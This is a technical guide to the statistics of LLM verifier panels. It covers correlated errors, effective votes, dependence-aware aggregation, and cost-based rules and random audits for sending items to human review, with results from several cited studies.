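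Switching off sampling uses less compute, but there is little evidence about how it affects accuracy. *Rating Roulette* concludes that it hurts performance, because balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average of single runs with sampling on. For each of the three models, the difference is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, so the results are compatible with no effect.

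A fixed verdict can also hide how close the decision was. *Committee-Based Sample Selection* gives an example with four models that predict coin tosses. For one coin, each model assigns heads a probability of 55% or 60%, so all four vote for heads and the vote entropy is 0, even though each model's prediction is close to even. If four verifiers passed an item at those rates and each ran once with sampling on, their verdicts would be unanimous only 14% of the time.

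Repeating only the items on which the panel split saves money and can turn a split into a consensus, but it can't reveal items on which the panel agreed only by chance. If four verifiers each pass an item on 80% of runs, they will be unanimous on the first run 41% of the time, and the team will never learn that their verdicts vary between runs. Repeating a random sample of the unanimous items as well would show how often this happens.

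Each verifier should have one column in the ratings table, holding the majority verdict from its repeat runs, with its flip rate recorded separately. If repeat runs were entered as extra verifiers, five runs of one model would outvote three other models, and their agreement with one another would inflate the coefficient.

More runs also can't replace more verifiers. The variance of the panel's average pass rate on an item is B/G + W/(G × r), where B is the variance of the verifiers' pass rates, W is the average variance between runs of the same verifier, G is the number of verifiers, and r is the number of runs each. For verifiers like those on the third item above, B is 0.09 and W is 0.15. Four verifiers with one run each give a variance of 0.060, and five runs each reduce it to 0.030. Using the same 20 calls on 20 different verifiers would give 0.012, if the verifiers err independently.

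## Verifiers that make the same mistakes

When four verifiers all pass a claim, a team will usually treat it as sound. How safe that is depends on whether the verifiers' errors are independent. If each verifier is wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.1⁴ of the items, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that all four verifiers get the same 5% of items wrong because they share a blind spot. On the other items they err independently, just often enough to keep each verifier's total error rate at 10%. All four are now wrong on 500 items in 10,000, although no verifier has become less accurate.

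Agreement statistics would make the second panel look better. Two verifiers match on 82% of items when their errors are independent and on 91% with the blind spot. If half the items of each kind are faulty, kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.81. But a unanimous verdict is wrong about 1 time in 16 with the blind spot, compared with 1 in 6,600 when errors are independent.

### The effective number of votes

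Error correlation measures how far two verifiers err on the same items. If their error rates are a and b, it is

r = (share of items both get wrong − a × b) / √[a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)].

This is the phi coefficient from earlier, calculated on right and wrong instead of pass and fail. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when both verifiers are wrong on exactly the same items.

Correlated errors make the panel's average vote less reliable. For n verifiers with an average error correlation of r, the variance of that average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what independent errors would give. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent verifiers that would have the same variance:

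effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

The four verifiers with the blind spot have an r of 0.47, so they are worth 1.7 votes. Nine verifiers are worth two votes when 1 + 8r equals 4.5, so r is about 0.44. At that correlation and a 10% error rate, when one verifier is wrong, any other is also wrong about half the time, compared with one time in ten if their errors were independent. Adding verifiers with the same correlation helps little, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, about 2.3.

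The number of effective votes measures variance, not the accuracy of a majority vote. If three of five verifiers always make the same mistakes and the other two err independently, the average correlation is 0.30, which gives 2.3 effective votes. But the three always outvote the other two, so the majority verdict is only as accurate as any one of the three.

### Nine judges from seven families

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as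 correct. A fourth test used RewardBench, where one of two answers is objectively better.

| Task | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Predicted accuracy with independent errors | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
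| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The predictions for the inference tasks come from a simulation. Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses each pair of labels on easy, medium and hard items, then drew the judges' votes independently. On these tasks, the real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one.

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other tasks. But Kohli used the labelled answers to identify the best judge, which was not the same model on every task, so a team without labelled items would not know which one to choose. The finding is compatible with that of Verga and colleagues, whose panel beat one large judge, because a large judge is not necessarily the best one for a task.

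On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all be right on about 29 items and all wrong on almost none. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Comparing that figure with the panel's favours people, because the annotators' own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them make never counts as an error.

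Difficulty explains only part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. But Kohli measures difficulty by human disagreement, which misses items that are easy for people and hard for models. This limitation matters for explaining the correlation, but it matters less to a team that relies on the panel, because the verifiers fail together whatever the cause.

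Changing the prompt wording, label order or temperature left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Tasks with firmer answers

The RewardBench result suggests that contestable labels are not the only cause of the correlation. Errors were more correlated there than on the inference tasks, but the panel's shortfall was smaller, at 6.8 points, because the judges made fewer errors.

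Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation among newer models. On 400 RewardBench items, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56, which made the three judges worth 1.41 effective votes. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, were worth 3.75 effective votes on the same items, but their average accuracy was only 63%. Their majority was right on 60% of items when ties counted as errors, compared with 93% for the three stronger models. A team that chose between these panels by effective votes alone would pick the less accurate one.

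Models also share errors on factual multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the same study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion from the 98.4% figure that the group "knows" the answer is therefore doubtful.

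Unanimous errors can be much rarer when models have to produce an answer themselves. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different developers each solve the same problems once. The models never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but they did on 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500. The rate was 3.0% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu describes the rate in mathematics as near zero, but it was 4.0% on OlympiadBench, another mathematics benchmark.

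Liu's formula for this rate shows why shared errors are more likely with pass-or-fail verdicts. Its simplest form multiplies the probability that all n models are wrong by sⁿ, where s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. If s is 0.5, four models that are all wrong give that same answer 1 time in 16. But when the only verdicts are pass and fail, each item has just one wrong verdict, so s is 1 and models that are all wrong always agree.

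A team can sometimes avoid this problem by asking verifiers for the answer instead of a verdict. To check a claim that a regulator approved a drug in 2019, for example, each verifier could extract the year from the documents without seeing the claim, and a program could compare the years.

### High agreement without detection

Teams often use agreement as a confidence score and accept the answer that most runs or models give. Ding (2026) tested this practice in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*. In a graduate course, 53 participants ran models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times on each of their assigned GPQA and AIME questions. For each question, Ding compared the share of runs that gave the most common answer with whether that answer was right. Across twelve comparisons, the rank correlation ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

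On GPQA, the usefulness of high agreement depended on the model:

| Model | Majority answer wrong, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but keeping only its high-agreement answers cut the error rate by just 4 points. On 28% of the questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement.

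Part of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding reordered the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them. A bias toward certain letters would produce consistent answers as long as the options stayed in their original order. Norman and colleagues found a similar position bias behind high self-agreement.

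Models from different providers can also agree on a wrong answer, although there is less evidence for this. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on ten of those, compared with about five expected by chance. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 was small enough to be due to chance. Ding notes that some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make two correct models appear to share an error.

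Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, provide a starker example with two verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark. The verifiers read dossiers of output from network routers and judged whether the evidence showed that a configuration change had worked. Zhang and colleagues took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. Every copy had one visible defect:

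- an outdated snapshot
- output from a command that the dossier did not declare
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw device output.

Both verifiers accepted all six clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones, so they agreed on every dossier but detected none of the defects. S and AC1 are both 1.00, while kappa and alpha are undefined because every verdict is a pass.

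A simple rule-based checker accepted the six clean dossiers and rejected the 24 altered ones. Zhang and colleagues had written it for these four defects, so its success doesn't show that it would catch others. The experiment is also small, and both verifiers come from OpenAI, but it shows that verifiers can agree perfectly without detecting any defects, and that a team should write a rule for any defect it can define precisely.

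### Measures that need known answers

A team can't tell from the verdicts alone whether its verifiers share errors; it also needs items with known answers. Suppose two verifiers match on 90 of 100 pass-or-fail items. They may each be wrong on ten items, with five in common, which gives an error correlation of 0.44. Or they may each be wrong on five items, with none in common, which gives −0.05.

The same is true of the ten claims. All four verifiers returned a pass or a fail on claims 1 to 7. If the votes are assigned as before, with verifier A the strictest, and claims 5 and 7 are faulty and the others sound, the average error correlation is 0.43 and the panel is worth 1.7 votes. If claim 4, which every verifier passed, is also faulty, the correlation rises to 0.63 and the panel is worth 1.4 votes. Alpha is the same in both cases because the votes are the same.

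Error consistency, which is closely related to error correlation, is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each verdict is right or wrong. Its observed agreement is the share of items on which both verifiers are right or both are wrong. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of verdicts that match. Its expected agreement is the share that their accuracies would produce if they erred independently. Unlike ordinary kappa, error consistency is zero when the verifiers agree only as often as their accuracies predict, so it excludes agreement that accurate verifiers would reach anyway. For equally accurate verifiers, it equals the error correlation.

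Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend error consistency to questions with several options. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probability that each model assigns to each option. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from those probabilities. For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

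a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then has the same form as the other chance-corrected coefficients.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and both are wrong on the same 24. Error consistency is 0.33 regardless of which wrong options they choose. If each model puts all its probability on one answer, CAPA is 0.45 when they choose the same wrong option on all 24 questions and 0.05 when they choose different wrong options on all 24. For pass-or-fail verdicts without probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

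Goel and colleagues used CAPA to show that a judge can share errors with the model it is judging. Nine LLM judges marked other models' free-text answers as correct or wrong, without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. This held for every judge after controlling for the models' accuracy, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A team that uses verifiers to check AI-written work should therefore compare the verifiers' errors with those of the model that wrote the work, as well as with one another's.

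### Voting rules that allow for dependence

If a team knows that two verifiers usually err together, it can give their joint vote less weight. Suppose verifiers A, B and C are each right 90% of the time, and half the items are sound. A and B pass an item, and C fails it. If all three err independently, the probability that the item is sound is 90%. But if A and B always return the same verdict, their two votes count as one against C's, and the probability is 50%.

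Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate such adjustments from the votes themselves. An Ising model, which comes from statistical physics, describes how units in a system tend to align with one another. Here the units are the judges' votes. If xⱼ is 1 when judge j passes an item and 0 when it fails it, the logarithm of the odds that the item is sound is

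b₀ + Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ bⱼₖxⱼxₖ.

The first sum is an ordinary weighted vote, and the second adjusts it for each pair of judges that both pass the item. If each pair's joint effect on the model's odds is the same for sound and faulty items, the second sum is zero, and the dependence between judges affects only the estimates of b₀ and the weights.

The method needs no known answers. An algorithm alternates between estimating each item's probable label from the votes and re-estimating the model from those labels. With six LLM judges, it gave these accuracies, averaged over 20 trials:

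| Task | Majority vote | Weighted majority | Ising, same dependence on all items | Ising, dependence varies with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity of a comment | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Correctness of a summary | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The method gains a substantial 8 to 10 points over a plain majority vote, but it needs a large batch of items. With six judges, the fullest model has 43 values to estimate, compared with 13 for a weighted vote that allows each judge different error rates on sound and faulty items. The results in the table used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items for each task. The table omits the best single judge, which beat every method in Kohli's main comparison on three of the four tasks.

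Other tests of dependence-aware rules have been less encouraging. Kohli found that weights based on error correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Hossain and colleagues tried two rules that rank items by how independent their support is and keep only the best-supported ones. None of the 11 factuality and code settings they screened met all the criteria for using these rules, including an improvement over a plain majority. These rules choose which verdicts to keep instead of changing them, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from Ising models.

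No voting rule can detect an error that every verifier makes. If all four verifiers pass a faulty item, its votes are identical to those for a sound item that all four pass, so any rule based only on votes must treat the two alike. The rule can assign lower confidence to unanimous passes, but it can't identify the faulty items among them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all 30 dossiers received the same votes, so even a perfect model of the dependence between verifiers could not have distinguished them.

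Without known correct answers, an algorithm may also treat a shared bias as the truth. If most judges favour long answers, length may explain their votes better than quality does. *CARE*, another aggregation method, is designed to separate true quality from shared influences such as verbosity and style. Kohli says it cuts aggregation errors by up to 25%, but doubts that any such method can overcome correlations as widespread as those among the nine judges.

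A set of items with known answers guards against this, and Hossain and colleagues use about 100 for their methods. That is enough to reveal a large problem but not to measure the correlation precisely. A verifier with a 10% error rate makes only about ten errors on 100 items, so one or two shared errors can change the estimated correlation considerably.

### Do different model families help?

Models from one developer may share blind spots because they tend to share training data and methods, which is a reason to use several model families. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a panel from one family could also be lenient towards work by a related model.

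The measured benefit of mixing models is usually modest. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeat runs of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. At those correlations, a panel of four would be worth 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 independent votes. Using several models instead of one therefore helped more than drawing them from several families. In Kohli's MNLI test, the correlation was about 0.44 for same-family pairs and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

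Strong models from different providers can be as correlated as those from the same provider. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 among frontier models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. In that paper, two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. According to the paper, there is no known public link between the two, so a team could not have predicted this overlap from their names.

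Mixing strong and weak models reduces correlation more, but it doesn't always improve verdicts. In Hossain and colleagues' RewardBench test, pairs of one frontier and one open-weight model had a correlation of 0.07. Adding five open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% accuracy.

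*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested family diversity more directly by having a second model audit the first stage of a fact-checking system. Using an auditor from another family, Gemma, did not reduce shared errors. Gemma's errors were more like those of a large Qwen model than a smaller Qwen model's errors were. The arrangement with errors least like those of the large Qwen judge (error consistency 0.34) gained 10.0 points when it replaced that judge, while the most similar arrangement (0.65) gained 3.0. The study covered only six arrangements and two judges, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it supports choosing verifiers by their measured errors instead of by family.

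Teams can also vary what the verifiers do. A verifier that searches for sources, one that runs code, and one that applies a fixed rule fail in different ways, even if the first two use the same model. Zhou and Lin apply this idea to panels that judge factual claims without consulting sources. They send the claims a panel accepts to a verifier that checks them against evidence when their diagnostic shows a high risk that the panel's members will miss the same false claims.

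## Deciding which items go to human review

A team can choose items for human review by comparing the cost of each review with the loss it is likely to prevent. This is better than escalating every item on which the verifiers differ, which wastes reviewers' time if the lone dissenter is usually wrong and misses the errors that all the verifiers share.

### The cost rule

Let P be the probability that the panel's verdict on an item is wrong, given how its members voted. The panel's verdict here means the pass or fail that the software records if nobody intervenes, so the team needs a default for ties and for items that most verifiers find undecidable. If an uncaught error costs L, accepting the verdict has an expected cost of P × L. If a review costs c and reviewers are always right, the team should escalate when

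P × L > c, which is the same as P > c / L.

For example, if a review costs 5 and an uncaught error costs 50, the cut-off is 10%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version of the cut-off for reviewers who make mistakes. If an item is still wrong after review with probability r, the cut-off rises to c / L + r. For example, if reviewers leave 5% of items wrong, a 10% cut-off becomes 15%.

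The cut-off can also depend on the verdict. Passing a faulty claim might mean a loss of 50, while rejecting a sound one means a loss of only 10 because its author can resubmit it. The team should then escalate a pass when its chance of being wrong is above 10%, and a fail when that chance is above 50%.

Review costs are fairly easy to measure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, multiplies reviewers' time by their hourly pay. The cost of an error is usually harder to estimate, but a team can check its guess against the cut-off it uses for review. Sending an item to review once the chance of error reaches 10% implies that preventing one error is worth the cost of ten reviews.

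### Why a disagreement score can't supply P

A 3–1 vote has the same entropy in every panel, but how often the majority is wrong depends on the verifiers. The table compares three panels of four verifiers, assuming that each verifier returns only pass or fail and that half the items of each kind are faulty. The second panel is the earlier one with a blind spot, in which all four verifiers get the same 5% of items wrong.

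| Panel | Majority wrong in a 3–1 vote | Unanimous verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% error rate, independent errors | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 10% error rate, with a shared blind spot | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 30% error rate, independent errors | 15.5% | 3.3% |

In the second panel, a rule that escalated every 3–1 vote and accepted every unanimous one would send the safer items to review.

A model's high confidence isn't enough reason to skip human review. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts the errors that LLM judges made when they gave their chosen label a probability of at least 90%. On RewardBench, GPT-4.1 was wrong in 6% of these confident judgments, and those mistakes made up 53% of all its errors. On JudgeBench, 22% of its confident judgments were wrong. A rule that escalated only judgments below 90% confidence would have missed all of these confident errors.

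The confidence a model states in words can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from short descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 out of 100 when it contained a weak hint, although its predictions were about equally far off in both cases.

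### Estimating P from reviewed items

The team therefore has to estimate P from items that people have checked:

1. Fix the panel, the prompts, and the handling of missing and undecidable verdicts.
2. Sort past items into groups by their votes, such as unanimous passes, unanimous fails, 3–1 votes, ties and mostly undecidable items.
3. Draw a random sample from every group, including the unanimous ones.
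4. Have reviewers judge the sampled items without seeing the votes.
5. Calculate the share of wrong panel verdicts in each group, with a confidence interval.
6. Escalate future items from the groups whose share exceeds the cut-off.

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers find two errors among 20 items, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. A team that is unsure can send the whole group to human review for a while, since each reviewed item adds a label. If it accepts the group instead, it gets more labels only if it keeps sampling items for review.

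*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, shows why the sample must include items on which verifiers agree. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, assessed the same 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One author then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements without seeing either judge's verdict. Disagreements made up half of this sample but only 8.4% of the full set, so the study weighted the two groups by their real frequency. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%.

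These figures imply that when the two judges agreed, both were wrong in about 5% to 6% of cases. Because the judges agreed so often, these cases made up roughly three fifths of DeepSeek's errors, and a team that reviewed only the disagreements would have missed them.

### A batch of 1,000 claims

In this invented example, a panel judges 1,000 claims, and calibration gives the error rates in the table. As before, a review costs 5 and an uncaught error costs 50, so the cut-off is 10%.

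| Votes | Claims | Panel wrong | Expected errors | Expected loss per claim if accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pass or fail | 800 | 3% | 24 | 1.50 | Accept |
| Passes and fails in conflict | 150 | 35% | 52.5 | 17.50 | Review |
| Mostly undecidable | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25.00 | Review |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.15% | 101.5 | | |

The team reviews 200 claims. If the reviewers are perfect, they catch 77.5 of the 101.5 expected errors, and the other 24 remain in the unanimous group. The reviews cost 1,000 and the remaining errors 1,200, for a total of 2,200. Reviewing nothing would cost 5,075, and reviewing everything 5,000.

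Accepting the unanimous claims is the right choice at these costs, because reviewing all 800 would cost 4,000 and prevent a loss of 1,200. But if an uncaught error cost 200, the cut-off would be 2.5% and every claim would need a review.

Dividing claims into finer groups can improve the result. Suppose the conflict group consists of 60 claims with a 3–1 vote, of which 5% are wrong, and 90 ties, of which 55% are wrong. Not reviewing the 60 claims would save 300 in review costs and add only 150 in expected losses. The grouping can also depend on information other than votes. If 40 of the unanimous claims were long technical ones with an error rate of 22%, reviewing them would cost 200 and prevent a loss of 440.

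Reviewers' mistakes raise the total cost and can change whether review is worthwhile. If 10% of reviewed claims are still wrong afterwards, 20 more errors remain and the total cost rises to 3,200, but review is still worthwhile. If conflicting claims are so hard that reviewers leave 30% of them wrong, the cut-off error rate for reviewing that group is 40%. Its actual error rate is 35%, so reviewing it would cost more than it saves.

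### Auditing unanimous verdicts

The 3% error rate for unanimous claims is an estimate that depends on the quality of the checks used to produce it, and the actual rate can rise without any change in the votes. In Kohli's test with nine judges, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. The team therefore needs to keep reviewing a random sample of unanimous claims, even though the cost rule accepts the group as a whole.

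If a random sample of n claims contains no errors, the group's error rate is, with 95% confidence, below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the exact binomial bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, for the case of no errors.

| Checks without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Forty clean checks are enough to show that the unanimous group's error rate is below the 10% cut-off, but they are compatible with more than 50 errors among the 800 claims. At the true error rate of 3%, a sample of 40 would contain no errors about 30% of the time. A single error among the 40 would raise the upper bound to 11%, above the cut-off, although the best estimate would be only 2.5%.

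To show an error rate below 1%, a team needs about 300 checks that find no errors, at a cost of 1,500. It could spread them over several batches, for example 40 claims in each of eight, if the panel and the kind of work stay the same. The team has to choose the claims at random. Reviewers who pick suspicious-looking claims will find more errors, but the formula won't apply to their sample.

Accepted items can contain errors that no model in the system would correct. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a router for labelling e-commerce data that chooses between two models and human review. It sent 305 of 1,405 test items to people. For 51% of these items, neither model gave the correct label, compared with 13% of the items the router kept. Its selection was therefore sensible, but it kept so many items that it still missed nearly half of those that neither model labelled correctly.

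### When reviewer time is fixed

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewer hours and can't review everything above the cut-off. They can rank items by P × L / c, the expected loss prevented per unit of review cost, and work down the list.

With time for 100 of the 1,000 claims, the team would review the 50 mostly undecidable ones and 50 of the conflicting ones. It would catch 42.5 errors on average, compared with about 10 if it chose 100 claims at random. If undecidable claims take three times as long to review because reviewers have to look for documents, the conflicting claims come first. In the time needed to review 100 conflicting claims, the team would catch 35 errors, compared with about 17 if it spent that time on undecidable ones. Either way, the team should set aside some time for random audits.

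Ranking by vote entropy would give a worse order, because it puts claims that every verifier finds undecidable last.

Lail adds another reason not to rank by uncertainty alone. A judge can be uncertain because it lacks information about an item or because people themselves disagree about it, and more human labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, where the judge had to predict how people's labels would be distributed. When experts had time for only 10% of the items, ranking by an estimate of the first kind alone removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for ranking by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, nearly as much, without any estimate of uncertainty. These results also may not carry over to catching wrong verdicts, which is a different task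 from predicting the spread of opinion.

### Matching the response to the signal

Human review isn't always the best first step. The votes on the ten claims call for several different responses.

| Claims | Votes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, 7 | Unanimous pass or fail | Accept, subject to random audits |
| 5, 6 | Passes and fails in conflict | Adjudicate |
| 8 | Three passes, one undecidable | Read the reason for the undecidable verdict |
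| 9 | One pass, three undecidable | Add evidence or clarify the criterion, then rerun the panel |
| 10 | Two passes, one fail, one missing | Repeat the failed call, then adjudicate |

When verifiers disagree, a reviewer should judge the claim from the evidence before reading the verifiers' reasons, because a fluent explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

When most verifiers mark a claim undecidable, it should get new evidence or a clearer criterion before it goes to human review, because a reviewer with the same documents may not be able to decide either. A clearer criterion also helps with later items.

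Repeating a failed call takes little effort, but it can't always settle an item. Claim 10 has a conflict whatever the fourth verdict is. A rerun is more useful on a claim with three passes and a missing verdict, because the fourth verdict could reveal a conflict.

*VeriHarness*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), automates part of this work for AI agents that produce reports and spreadsheets. The system compares ten attempts by one model at the same task. Where the attempts differ, the same model looks for a check that can distinguish the competing answers, such as finding out which version of a financial report is final. It leaves the question open unless the evidence settles it. A separate process looks for evidence against the answers that all ten attempts share.

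The study measured how reliable agreement between attempts was on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts differed, at least one was right in 74% of cases, but the most common answer was right in 47%. Checking evidence can therefore recover correct answers that a vote would discard. Across five benchmarks, the full system raised Opus's average score from 49.6 for a single attempt to 56.1, while majority voting reached 50.4.

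Errors were harder to correct when all ten attempts agreed. On APEX-Agents, picking the best attempt gained 6.1 points over the average attempt when the attempts disagreed, but only 0.6 when they gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, the system had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake was in a later step. The 34% figure comes from repeated attempts by one model at long tasks, so it doesn't predict the error rate of a mixed panel that returns pass or fail.

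*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a framework for checking AI-produced research that keeps "undecided" as a possible verdict and splits a claim in two when one reading could be true and another false. In its example, a claim gives the largest value of x × e^(−x), for x of zero or more, as 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The software refuted the first reading and proved the second. A panel asked for one verdict might have disagreed, and no further evidence would have resolved the disagreement, because only the claim's author knows which reading was intended.

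The framework sends a claim to a human if it has a split reading, if the tools disagree, or if the result is inconclusive or a refutation. It gives less attention to claims that different kinds of tool have proved. Eigner and colleagues warn that a claim which every tool misreads in the same way will show no sign of a problem, and that only someone who knows what the claim was meant to say will notice the error. This is another reason for random audits, and it is why the auditor should start from the original claim instead of the software's restatement. The framework remains largely untested. Eigner and colleagues ran the checking software on two short claims and did not measure how many errors the whole process would catch.

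### Guarantees for accepted verdicts

Some teams want to promise a maximum error rate among the verdicts they accept. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to do this for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. When a judge isn't confident enough, the system passes the item to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system returns no verdict, and a team could send that item to a person.

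The user chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with the human majority, and δ, the acceptable risk that the method will miss this target. The user also supplies a calibration set of items with human labels, which had 500 items in most of the experiments. The method starts with a high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each threshold, it counts the accepted verdicts and the disagreements among them, and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. It stops as soon as the bound exceeds α and keeps the last threshold that passed.

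The next table gives an invented example in which α and δ are both 10%.

| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Disagreements with humans | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% |

The method gives 0.90. The observed rate at 0.85 is also below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 10%.

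This procedure is called fixed-sequence testing. The order of the thresholds is fixed in advance and the search ends at the first failure, so the total risk of choosing a threshold that only looks good by luck stays at δ. Trying many thresholds and picking the best would normally increase that risk. With these settings, the first threshold has to accept at least 22 items, because a smaller set would fail the test even if it contained no errors.

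With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted verdicts will agree with the human majority at a long-run rate of at least 1 − α. This guarantee assumes that the calibration items and the new items are independent draws from the same source. It applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole, so an individual verdict may be less reliable than that rate suggests. The human majority can also be wrong, so agreement with it doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct.

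With a target of 90% agreement, the method accepted 56% of items in tests on summaries and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate, without an upper bound, met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

*Trust or Escalate* also tests its method when the calibration answers and the new answers come from different models. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. At a target of 90%, coverage fell from 48% to 32%, though the paper describes the loss as small. The two groups of models came from a random split of one dataset, so a real change in the work could be more severe than the one tested.

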